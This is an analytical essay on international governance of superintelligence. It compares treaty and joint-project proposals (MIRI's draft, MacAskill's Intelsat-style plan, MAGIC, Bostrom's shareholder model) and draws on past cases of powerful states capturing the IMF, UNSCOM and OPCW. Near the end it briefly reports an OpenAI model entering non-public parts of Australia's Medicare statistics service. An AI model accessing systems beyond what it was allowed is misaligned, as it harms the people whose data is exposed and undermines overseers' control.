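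This is very different from the treaty he drafted with Akash Wasil, which would allow only one international consortium to develop powerful AI. In his recent articles, he proposes no such consortium and would let other AI development continue for defence and economic competition. The idea has some support in parliaments. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to press for an international agreement.

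Without a central agency, there is no Director-General who could abuse the job and no staff for a dominant member to capture, but someone must still decide which projects count as superintelligence. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. An inspector could not apply that test to a model before it is trained. Under his plan, each government in the coalition would judge its own laboratories and the coalition would judge outsiders, so a small country under sanctions could not count on a neutral body to hear its case.

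The MIRI draft at least has a procedure for disputes. A member accused of a violation must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, the case can go to the Council. This gives smaller members a hearing, though the US and China would judge the case.

### Does the agency forbid only one thing?

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse parts of their plan for authoritarian ends, including the central chip facilities and the tracking of researchers. They answer that superintelligence would be the greater source of tyranny, since perhaps one to ten people might control it, and that their treaty would prevent it from being built. They also expect shared control, narrow powers and transparency to limit abuse. Miotti's assurance that other AI would continue completes the defence, which is that the authority would forbid one activity,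 own no powerful AI and leave existing uses alone.

The claim about ownership is the most convincing. Companies would keep their models and chips. The agency could demand copies of models from the runs it monitored, but most of these would be smaller than the leading models of 2025. A corrupt Director-General could obstruct people and learn their secrets, but would have no superior AI to use against the member states. This protection might not last, because Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for ending the halt.

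People could keep using chatbots that developers had already trained, but operators would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. Leaving old models alone would also be risky. According to Persuasion, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. A ban on larger training runs would do nothing about a model like that once it existed.

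Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models available then would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They accept that once AI can automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. So the longer governments wait to sign, the harder it becomes to promise that existing uses will stay unrestricted.

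The weakest claim is that the agency forbids only one activity. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and few people would defend a right to build that. But nobody can recognise such a system in advance, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A company that trained a translation model with 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under that presumption unless the agency had granted an exception.

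The treaty's compute limits allow someone to train a small model at home, but its ban on research has no minimum size, so it applies even to people who own hardly any chips. If a student with a laptop found a much cheaper way to train general-purpose AI, the treaty could stop her from publishing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. They write that penalties might need to be severe and that states might even consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

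They do not claim to like this, and they have a precedent. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is produced, even if a private citizen produces it. It remains unsettled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its case against a magazine in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule. Nuclear secrecy also covers a much smaller part of science than secrecy about methods for training general-purpose AI would.

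The draft's research ban is meant to be narrow, but the text does not guarantee that it would stay so. The research division could redraw the categories, and the Director-General could move the boundary overnight for 30 days. The veto is a real check on both, since the US and China could each block a permanent widening of the ban. But if the two agreed to widen it, Kenya would have no vote with which to protect its own researchers.

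## The case for one AI project owned by several states

The MIRI draft would leave nobody with superior AI, at least while the halt lasted. Other researchers assume that somebody will build AGI anyway. They want several states to build it together, so that no single government or company controls it, and most would also forbid rival projects. Without such a ban, a member or an outsider could build a better system elsewhere, and shared control would mean little.

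The philosopher William MacAskill drew up the most detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought is a non-profit research group that studies how the world might handle very rapid progress in AI. MacAskill compares a shared project with the main alternatives, including one run by the US government alone. He thinks a coalition would lower the risk that one country uses AGI to set up a dictatorship. He also thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate, but less feasible and more prone to deadlock.

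MacAskill has two reasons to trust a coalition of democracies more than a single democracy. Each member would fear being overpowered by the others and would insist on checks. Also, few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so a typical member of the group is safer than one leader picked at random. Suppose that one leader in ten would seize power if given the chance. With a single country in charge, the risk is 10 per cent. If nine leaders had one vote each and their characters were unrelated, the chance that at least five were would-be dictators would be about 0.09 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes equal votes, which MacAskill's plan does not provide.

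### Who would join, and what they would give up

MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the US and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. It would have nine founding members. Five of them (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries could buy in later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, and he leaves China out because he presumes the US would refuse to include it.

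The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. AGI would then arrive sooner, but the project would be far enough ahead of its competitors to slow down or stop at dangerous moments.

In return, members would give up training their own frontier models. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix sets a milder ban than his summary describes. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model would not learn to automate AI research. At the rate used earlier, a run of that size would occupy about a million H100 chips for a month. The threshold is a thousand times the upper limit in the MIRI draft, so companies could keep training very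 large models for their own purposes.

Non-member countries that respected the threshold and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. All other non-members would lose AI-related trade.

### What the votes allow

Countries would get votes according to their equity, or share of ownership. Companies and individuals could buy equity but couldn't vote. The last column of the table shows what would happen if companies bought all the equity for sale.

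| Owner | Share of equity | Share of votes if companies buy all the equity on sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 67.5% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 13% |
| Later buyers | 23% | 0% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. These seem to include setting the threshold for training outside the project and granting permission to exceed it, because neither is on the treaty's list of major decisions. If so, the US could approve a large training run by an American company and refuse one by a German company.

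Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. They include:

- which company builds the AI
- what limits to set on the values and loyalties that developers train into it
- when to deploy a model or release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- whom to exclude from membership, and which outsiders are in good standing
- how to enforce the treaty, and whether to amend it

If every share carried a vote, the US would have 52% of the votes, 14⅔ percentage points short of two thirds. The eight other founders hold 15 points, so the nine together could pass a major decision with a third of a point to spare. The eight would find it harder to block one. Even if every country in good standing joined them, they would have only 25 points and would need more than 8 of the 23 points on sale to exceed one third. The US could block any decision alone, including enforcement against itself.

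The other founders' position gets worse as companies buy equity. If companies held all 23 points, only 77 points would carry votes, and the US would have 52 of them, more than two thirds and enough to make every major decision alone. The same would be true before anyone had bought the equity on sale, unless the members counted non-voting and unsold shares in the total. The draft treaty leaves that open.

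MacAskill's main text protects against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The US would need the support of five of the other eight, so any four of them could block a decision it wanted. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together block a decision that every other member supported. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so governments that copied it would lose the strongest check in the plan.

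Countries outside the founding group would have little say in either version. Half of the 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and the other half by population. India would receive roughly 1 per cent of all the equity and Kenya about 0.06 per cent. MacAskill concedes that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone besides the US a say.

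The unequal votes also weaken his argument about democratic leaders. When one member holds 52 per cent of the votes, its leader decides every ordinary question, whatever the other eight leaders are like. Having several leaders is a safeguard only for the major decisions.

### Chips, switches and split keys

Besides votes, MacAskill proposes safeguards to stop the US from seizing the project's data centres once they contain AGI. Half of the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches that could shut the centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights so that nobody could open them without the consent of six founders.

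A note in Forethought's newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests splitting the key among the founders with a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, while countless lines pass through one point. Similarly, six points determine a fifth-degree polynomial curve. The project would encode the key as the point where such a curve crosses the vertical axis and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and find the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

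This protects a stored model better than a running one. Chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, at least inside the processor, so an operator with physical control of the machines might find a way to copy the weights.

MacAskill also doubts that the US would tolerate the kill switches. His fallback, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, is for each founder to own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy those chips. If each founder instead owned the chips on its territory, the US would keep half of the computing power whatever the others did.

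### A stricter monopoly and a looser laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a much tighter monopoly, held by a consortium that also appears in the treaty Miotti proposed with Wasil. All training above about 10²⁴ FLOP would take place in one highly secure facility, perhaps in Singapore. Member states would order cloud companies to prevent larger runs and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out.

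The consortium would also move more slowly than MacAskill's project. Its scientists would first try to build systems that are as capable as existing models and that they could prove safe, and would stop if they failed. They would then work on narrow scientific problems, such as developing new medicines, before attempting powerful general-purpose systems.

Every country could join and share the benefits, but few would see the sensitive work. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison if they leaked secrets. They could not work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it with scientists from member states. This secrecy makes theft harder, but it would also make it hard for most members to find out whether the facility's managers were abusing their position.

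*Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a way to give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues specify no voting rules, so it is unclear who would exercise this oversight or who could dismiss the director. They set aside whether governments would agree to the plan, and they admit that a single centre might slow safety research. A network of fewer than ten laboratories would allow more variety but somewhat weaken security and control.

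A "CERN for AI" usually means a laboratory that several states fund and run together. At CERN, every member state has one vote on the governing council, even though Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. Like CERN, the AI laboratory would have no monopoly unless its members also signed a treaty against rival projects. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that any version now feasible would be big enough to gain a commanding lead. He also expects that a laboratory with staff from all over the world would have trouble keeping secrets.

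### Doubts among the supporters

MacAskill supports a joint project only tentatively and does not plan to develop the idea further. He hesitates mainly because the arrangement would be so unusual, because a bureaucratic project might make worse decisions, and because it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, because he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will improve its own software less dramatically than he feared, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, a monopoly would be less useful, since its main purpose is to buy time in an emergency.

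Two of his colleagues, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, had earlier judged in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They were very unsure. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, such as secretly training a model to obey the chief executive. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives everyone else access.

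A single project could preserve some of this by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders could reverse that policy at will, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling. Hadshar and Davidson, writing about a project closely tied to the US government, asked what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it was hugely powerful. They had seen no plan that came close to answering this. Foreign vetoes and split keys would answer part of their question, but only if they still worked after the project had built AGI.

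### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom would spread ownership through the stock market instead of a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government, probably the US, could still regulate the companies, vet their staff and halt a dangerous project. It would promise not to nationalise them or force out foreign owners. Bostrom thinks property law is better tested than a new international organisation, and that influential shareholders would have a personal reason to defend their property rights.

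He supports the claim that ownership would be wider with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned by the US alone would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes, because nearly 96 per cent of the world's people would have none.

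This argument counts against an American national project but not against MacAskill's. If citizens shared their country's stake equally, and the third of the equity outside the founding group were split evenly among everyone else, his project would score about 0.6. Those assumptions are generous, and spreading equity this way would not spread control equally, because the US would still have most of the votes.

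Shareholding has the same weakness. Founders who want to keep control could easily do so by giving some shares more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, the company issues three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1 per cent would cast about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only an illustration, and he would prefer votes to be widely distributed.

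| Plan | What it would monopolise | Who would govern it |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, unless it grants permission | Member states, with most votes held by the US |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | All training above about 10²⁴ FLOP | Member states, with no voting rules specified |
| CERN for AI | Nothing, without a separate ban on rivals | Member states, with one vote each if it copied CERN |
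| Open global investment | Nothing if there are several companies | Shareholders, under the host government's laws |

Open global investment would keep the competition that Hadshar and Davidson value if it involved several companies. With only one, the US might license only that company and press other countries to ban competitors, and power would be about as concentrated as in a joint project. Bostrom is not strongly convinced of the model, which he developed partly so that people could compare it with other options. It is the closest of the four to present arrangements, so it would be easier to adopt but would restrain the US government least.

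### Can the other owners restrain the member in charge?

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea of MacAskill's plan is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while letting the US "call the shots day to day". This makes the plan easier for Washington to accept. MacAskill suggests that the allies' threats to withhold chips or machines might not need to be very credible, because the US would be giving up so little. The allies would therefore also gain little, except influence over the major decisions.

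The other founders could vote to stop the project from deploying a model, but the contractor, probably an American company, would learn first what the model could do. It might use the model internally for months, to write software or plan further research, and the draft treaty does not define when internal use counts as deployment. Unless the other founders had their own engineers inside the project, they would have to rely on what the contractor told them when they voted.

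The physical checks would therefore matter more than the votes. If the US seized the data centres on its soil, it would have half of the chips and a stored model that it could not open without five other founders. The allies could shut down the other chips and stop selling the US the equipment to make more. A president who planned such a seizure would have to copy the weights in advance or accept a serious setback. A president would face neither obstacle with a purely American project, so MacAskill is right that sharing the project would restrain the US more than letting it build AGI alone.

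But these obstacles are strongest before the project succeeds. A country with a working copy of AGI might no longer need its allies' chips or engineers. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them had gained a decisive advantage. The project as a whole poses a similar problem. *AGI and World Government* (MacAskill, Forethought) accepts that the first project to build AGI might be free to choose whether to give power back to anyone else.

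MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, and its members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The US accepted a smaller share of the votes when Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement, but everyone had expected its technical lead to shrink. The US's allies in an AGI project would have promised not to build a rival project, so they might have no prospect of catching up and little to bargain with.

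## Would the strongest member state control it?

MacAskill would give the US 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win most decisions on its own. Few international organisations give any member that large a share, but strong states have often got their way with far less. An AI authority would be especially vulnerable to such influence, because its strongest members would also control the chips and expertise it needed.

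### Six routes to control

A strong state can gain influence over an international body in at least six ways:

1. It gets extra votes. The founders tie votes to money or computing power, and the largest contributor ends up with enough to pass decisions or block them.
2. It pays a large part of the budget, then delays its payments when it dislikes a decision. The staff learn which decisions put their salaries at risk.
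3. It influences who leads the body. In November 1996 the US vetoed a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him.
4. It lends the body staff, an arrangement known as secondment. These experts expect to return to their old employer, and some may keep working for it in the meantime.
5. It supplies intelligence. Inspectors need leads to know where to look, and the state with the best spies chooses which leads to pass on.
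6. It threatens to leave, and the other members make concessions to keep it.

Several forms of influence can work together without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the US gives an AI licensor a tip about a data centre in India. Engineers on loan from American laboratories inspect it and recommend a long review. The director, who needs US support for a second term, agrees. The review sets India back a year, although the US never voted against it.

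A member state has more influence over an international organisation when it threatens to leave than when it leaves. In January 2025 the US gave notice that it would quit the World Health Organization, which then cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The organisation kept operating, and the US would lose its say in the organisation's decisions by leaving.

### Who can block a decision at the IMF

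When a decision at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) needs 85 per cent of the votes, any member with more than 15 per cent can block it, which is why the United States has a veto. The table below applies this test to the present voting shares.

| Member or group | Share of votes | Everyone else's share | Can it block an 85% decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 83.5% | Yes |
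| Japan | 6.1% | 93.9% | No |
| China | 6.1% | 93.9% | No |
| Germany, Britain, France and Italy together | 16.4% | 83.6% | Yes |
| Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together | 14.2% | 85.8% | No |

Only the US can do this alone. The four European countries would have to agree among themselves, and the five emerging economies would need nearly one more percentage point.

The threshold has also moved in the Americans' favour. Amending the Fund's founding articles originally took 80 per cent of the votes. As the US share fell towards 20 per cent in the 1970s, the members raised the requirement to 85 per cent, and the change took effect in 1978.

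A member can use such a veto by doing nothing. In December 2010 the Fund's governors approved a reform to shift votes towards China and other emerging economies. The reform could not take effect until the US accepted it, and Congress did not agree until December 2015.

But a veto can only block decisions. The US can't use it to make the Fund lend to a friendly government, because an ordinary loan needs a majority on the Fund's executive board and the US has far less than that. If its influence came only from votes, the US could do little more than block decisions.

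### How strong states bend the rules

The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that much of the strongest state's influence is informal. In ordinary times, an organisation follows its rules and smaller members have a real say. When the strongest state has something vital at stake, it goes around the rules, for example by settling a matter privately with the organisation's head. The others put up with this because they expect it to happen rarely and because the organisation would be worth much less to them if that state left. The strongest state has a reason to hold back, since doing this all the time would drive the others away.

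The Mexican crisis of 1995 fits this account well. Mexico was close to defaulting on debts held largely by American investors, a year after joining a free-trade agreement with the US and Canada. Congress would not pay for a rescue. On 31 January President Bill Clinton announced a package that included $17.8 billion from the IMF, $10 billion more than the Fund had planned to lend. The Fund's board approved this the next day. The loan was nearly seven times Mexico's quota, the financial stake that normally limits how much a member can borrow. Several European directors were angry at how little time they had been given, but abstained instead of voting against it.

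Stone's account is less reassuring for AI than for lending. Most IMF loans matter little to the United States, so it can leave them to the staff. An authority that licensed frontier AI would have few routine cases, and a ruling on the world's most capable model would matter a great deal to the country whose company had built it, so interference would be common. The other members could leave in protest, but if members controlled the supply of chips, those that left might lose access to computing power. They would therefore have to put up with more interference than IMF members do.

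### Aid and loans for members of the Security Council

A state that lacks votes can try to buy them. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries serving two-year terms, so economists can check whether a country receives more money while it has a seat.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, uses aid records from 1946 to 2001 to compare what each country received during its term on the Council with what it received in other years. US aid was 59 per cent higher during a term, and aid from the UN itself was 8 per cent higher. For a typical developing country, the increase was about $16 million a year from the US and $1 million from the UN, rising to about $45 million and $8 million in years when the Council was often in the news. Much of the extra UN money came from the children's agency UNICEF, whose head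 has always been an American.

Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for a similar pattern at the IMF. In *Global Horse Trading* (2009), they studied 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the Council were more likely to take part in an IMF programme, after allowing for economic and political differences. These members' loans were no larger, but the study found some evidence that they came with fewer conditions. The researchers' later study of up to 314 loan arrangements between 1992 and 2008 found that Council members faced conditions about 30 per cent softer.

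These designs are fairly convincing. Comparing a country with itself removes lasting differences such as its size or its alliances, and in Kuziemko and Werker's data the extra US aid began when a country took its seat and ended when it left, which is hard to explain otherwise. But neither the aid figures nor the loan figures show how the countries voted, and some may have been paid for votes they would have cast anyway. The studies are therefore strong evidence that powerful states pay for influence, but weaker evidence that the payments change votes.

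In an AI authority, the payment could be chips or early access to a model. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, $16 million would buy roughly 500 of them. A country with little AI industry might find that hard to refuse, and the US could present it as ordinary technical assistance.

### American spies among the inspectors in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no spy planes and few analysts of its own, so it borrowed both. An American U-2 photographed sites for it, and many of its inspectors stayed on their own governments' payrolls.

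The help made UNSCOM effective. It destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and in the later 1990s it listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how officials were hiding evidence. But American intelligence agencies were also using UNSCOM for their own purposes. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that they had put hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had intercepted Iraqi military communications for about three years without telling the UN. US officials had said that their intelligence work in Iraq was meant to support the inspections.

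By then UNSCOM had stopped work in Iraq. Its inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. Iraq had long accused them of spying and did not let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors directly and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue, so inspectors no longer depended on their home governments for a salary.

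AI inspectors would face a stronger temptation, because an engineer who checks a data centre may be able to see what its customers are working on, or even copy a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also rely on member countries' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to find hidden chips, and it gives special support to independent checks by the US and China. The US and China could test each other's claims, but a third country accused of hiding a cluster would have few ways to show that the tip against it was false or invented.

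### The removal of José Bustani

The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani became the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 1997. In 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term, due to end in May 2005. By early 2002 the US wanted him out. It accused him of mismanaging the organisation's money and of acting without consulting its members. Bustani says the US wanted him gone because he had been persuading Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have let inspectors in and weakened the American case for war.

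In March 2002, the US asked the OPCW's executive council for a vote of no confidence in the organisation's director-general, José Bustani, and lost. It then called a special meeting of all the members. The US paid about 22 per cent of the budget, and delegates knew that this money was at risk if he stayed. On 22 April, 48 countries voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained.

The motion needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it passed with 48 of 55, or 87 per cent. Another 43 countries abstained, so fewer than half of the 98 that took part had supported it. If the rules had required two thirds of everyone taking part, the US would have needed 66 votes and the motion would have failed.

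Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. On 16 July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that if members could remove the head of an organization at will, he would be open to pressure and unable to act independently. The tribunal awarded Bustani his salary for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and another diplomat had been doing it for a year. The ruling gave later directors a precedent, but it came about fifteen months after the vote, when the invasion of Iraq was over.

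If the founders of an AI authority copied these rules, its head would be at least as easy to dismiss. The MIRI draft has the opposite weakness, because either the US or China could keep a favoured director in office.

### The IAEA contradicted the US, and the war went ahead

Inspectors do not always give in to the strongest member state. In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Its evidence included aluminium tubes, supposedly for enriching uranium, and documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger. The US gave the IAEA copies of the documents in February 2003, and the IAEA soon found that they were forged.

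On 7 March its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. He said the tubes were probably for rockets and the Niger documents were "not authentic". Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. American investigators searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

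The US then tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that the US had intercepted his telephone calls in search of material to use against him. Hardly any other government supported the campaign, and in June 2005 the US dropped its opposition. The agency's board reappointed him by consensus, and that October he and the IAEA won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Dependence on a strong state does not always lead to capture. The IAEA relied on the US for about a quarter of its regular budget and much of its intelligence, but the US did not capture it. The agency had its own experts, who could check the intelligence, and other members were willing to defend its director. It had also existed for nearly half a century, whereas the OPCW was only five years old when the US moved against Bustani. A new AI authority would be closer in age to the OPCW.

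Although the IAEA was independent enough to embarrass the US, it could not stop the US from invading Iraq. An AI inspectorate might likewise report honestly that an American company's model was unsafe but be unable to stop the company from deploying it. Such an authority would disappoint people who want it to prevent a catastrophe, and it would constrain only weaker countries even if no country controlled it.

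### Who has the leverage over AI

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the US hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample of large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the sample covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. If votes were allocated in proportion to these shares, the US could pass any decision alone under a two-thirds rule. Under an 85 per cent rule, it could block any decision, while China, with exactly 15 per cent, would just miss a veto.

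Other countries control parts of the supply chain, but they cannot easily turn this into votes. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but is not a member of the UN, and China would probably oppose giving it a seat. The Netherlands could stop the sale of ASML's machines, but it has already had to share that decision with the United States. Since 2019, after US pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China.

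The US still decides much of what China can buy in advanced chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip available to Chinese buyers under licence. He said China had ordered few because it is trying to develop its own chips, and he thought it was probably many years behind. That same week, the US restricted Chinese use of advanced chips through rented data centres abroad. Bessent has an interest in making the restrictions look effective, but if he is right, the US could offer China more chips, or threaten to allow fewer, whenever it wanted China's vote.

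Expertise is harder to count than chips but may be even more concentrated. The people who best understand how to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and a few work for government institutes such as Britain's. If an authority could not match the companies' salaries, it would have to borrow their staff, as UNSCOM borrowed staff from governments. Those staff might later have to judge their former employer or its main competitor.

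China has bargaining power because it is close behind the US in AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the US stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Neither country could rely on a halt that the other had not joined, so China has a claim to an equal place in the authority that its share of the chips would not give it.

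### The US-China dialogue so far

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but about much less than a joint authority. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Then, during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. A Chinese spokesman called the countries the "two leading AI powers".

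At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi formally set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed the dialogue and the channel. Trump calls the technology "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

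The channel might carry a warning if, for example, an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

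Two days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, the two sides promised to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that promise in writing.

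Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An authority run by both countries therefore looks unlikely for now, though a serious accident could change that quickly.

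### Control by two powers

If the US and China ran an authority together, each would be fairly safe from the other. Both could veto decisions, and both would have the spies and engineers to notice cheating. Other countries would be protected only when the two disagreed. Because they are rivals, they would often disagree, and many proposals to coerce a third country might fail. But the US and China also share an interest in staying ahead of everyone else.

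Rival powers have shared an interest in restricting other countries before. In August 1967, during the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which both kept their nuclear arsenals. India refused to sign, objecting that the treaty restricted countries without the bomb far more than those that had it.

The MIRI draft is more equal on paper, because the US and China would also have to stop large training runs. But they would keep their existing models, some of them bigger than any that other countries could then legally train, so a halt would preserve their lead while it lasted. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer countries have to approve each change. They expect the council to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, which might include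 the Netherlands but probably not Kenya.

Other countries might still prefer an authority controlled by both the US and China to one controlled by either alone. If the US alone controlled it, a Brazilian laboratory that lost its licence could appeal only to Washington. If China were also on the council, the laboratory could look for a sponsor in Beijing. Small states used the Cold War rivalry in this way, and some got aid from both sides, but the tactic stops working once the two powers agree.

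Even the modest arrangement between the US and China leaves other countries out. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. Australia would have received no warning through a channel that connects only the US and China.

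## What happened when international bodies were given ownership of a strategic resource

International inspectorates and lenders depend on what their member states choose to give them. A body that owned a strategic resource itself might be harder for them to pressure. Governments have proposed or agreed at least four times to put such a resource under international ownership: atomic materials in 1946 and 1957, communications satellites in 1964, and deep seabed minerals in 1982.

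### Why American advisers preferred ownership to inspection

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government had promised to seek international control of them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own and run every dangerous stage of the atomic industry. The plan is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the government committee in charge, and David Lilienthal, who chaired its five consultants.

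Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains why the consultants unanimously rejected the simpler idea they began with, a treaty banning atomic bombs and enforced by inspectors. Much of the work of processing uranium is the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs, so under a ban on bombs alone, inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with a legal factory. A single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs from the rest, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check the staff as well as the instruments, and keep track of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that talented people would take such dreary work, and thought that inspectors who did no research would fail to recognise new methods.

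Ownership would have made cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its operator wanted the ore for. The MIRI draft offers the same advantage for AI without international ownership, because it makes forbidden training runs illegal whatever their purpose. The consultants of 1946 needed an owner because they wanted production of the dangerous material to continue for peaceful uses.

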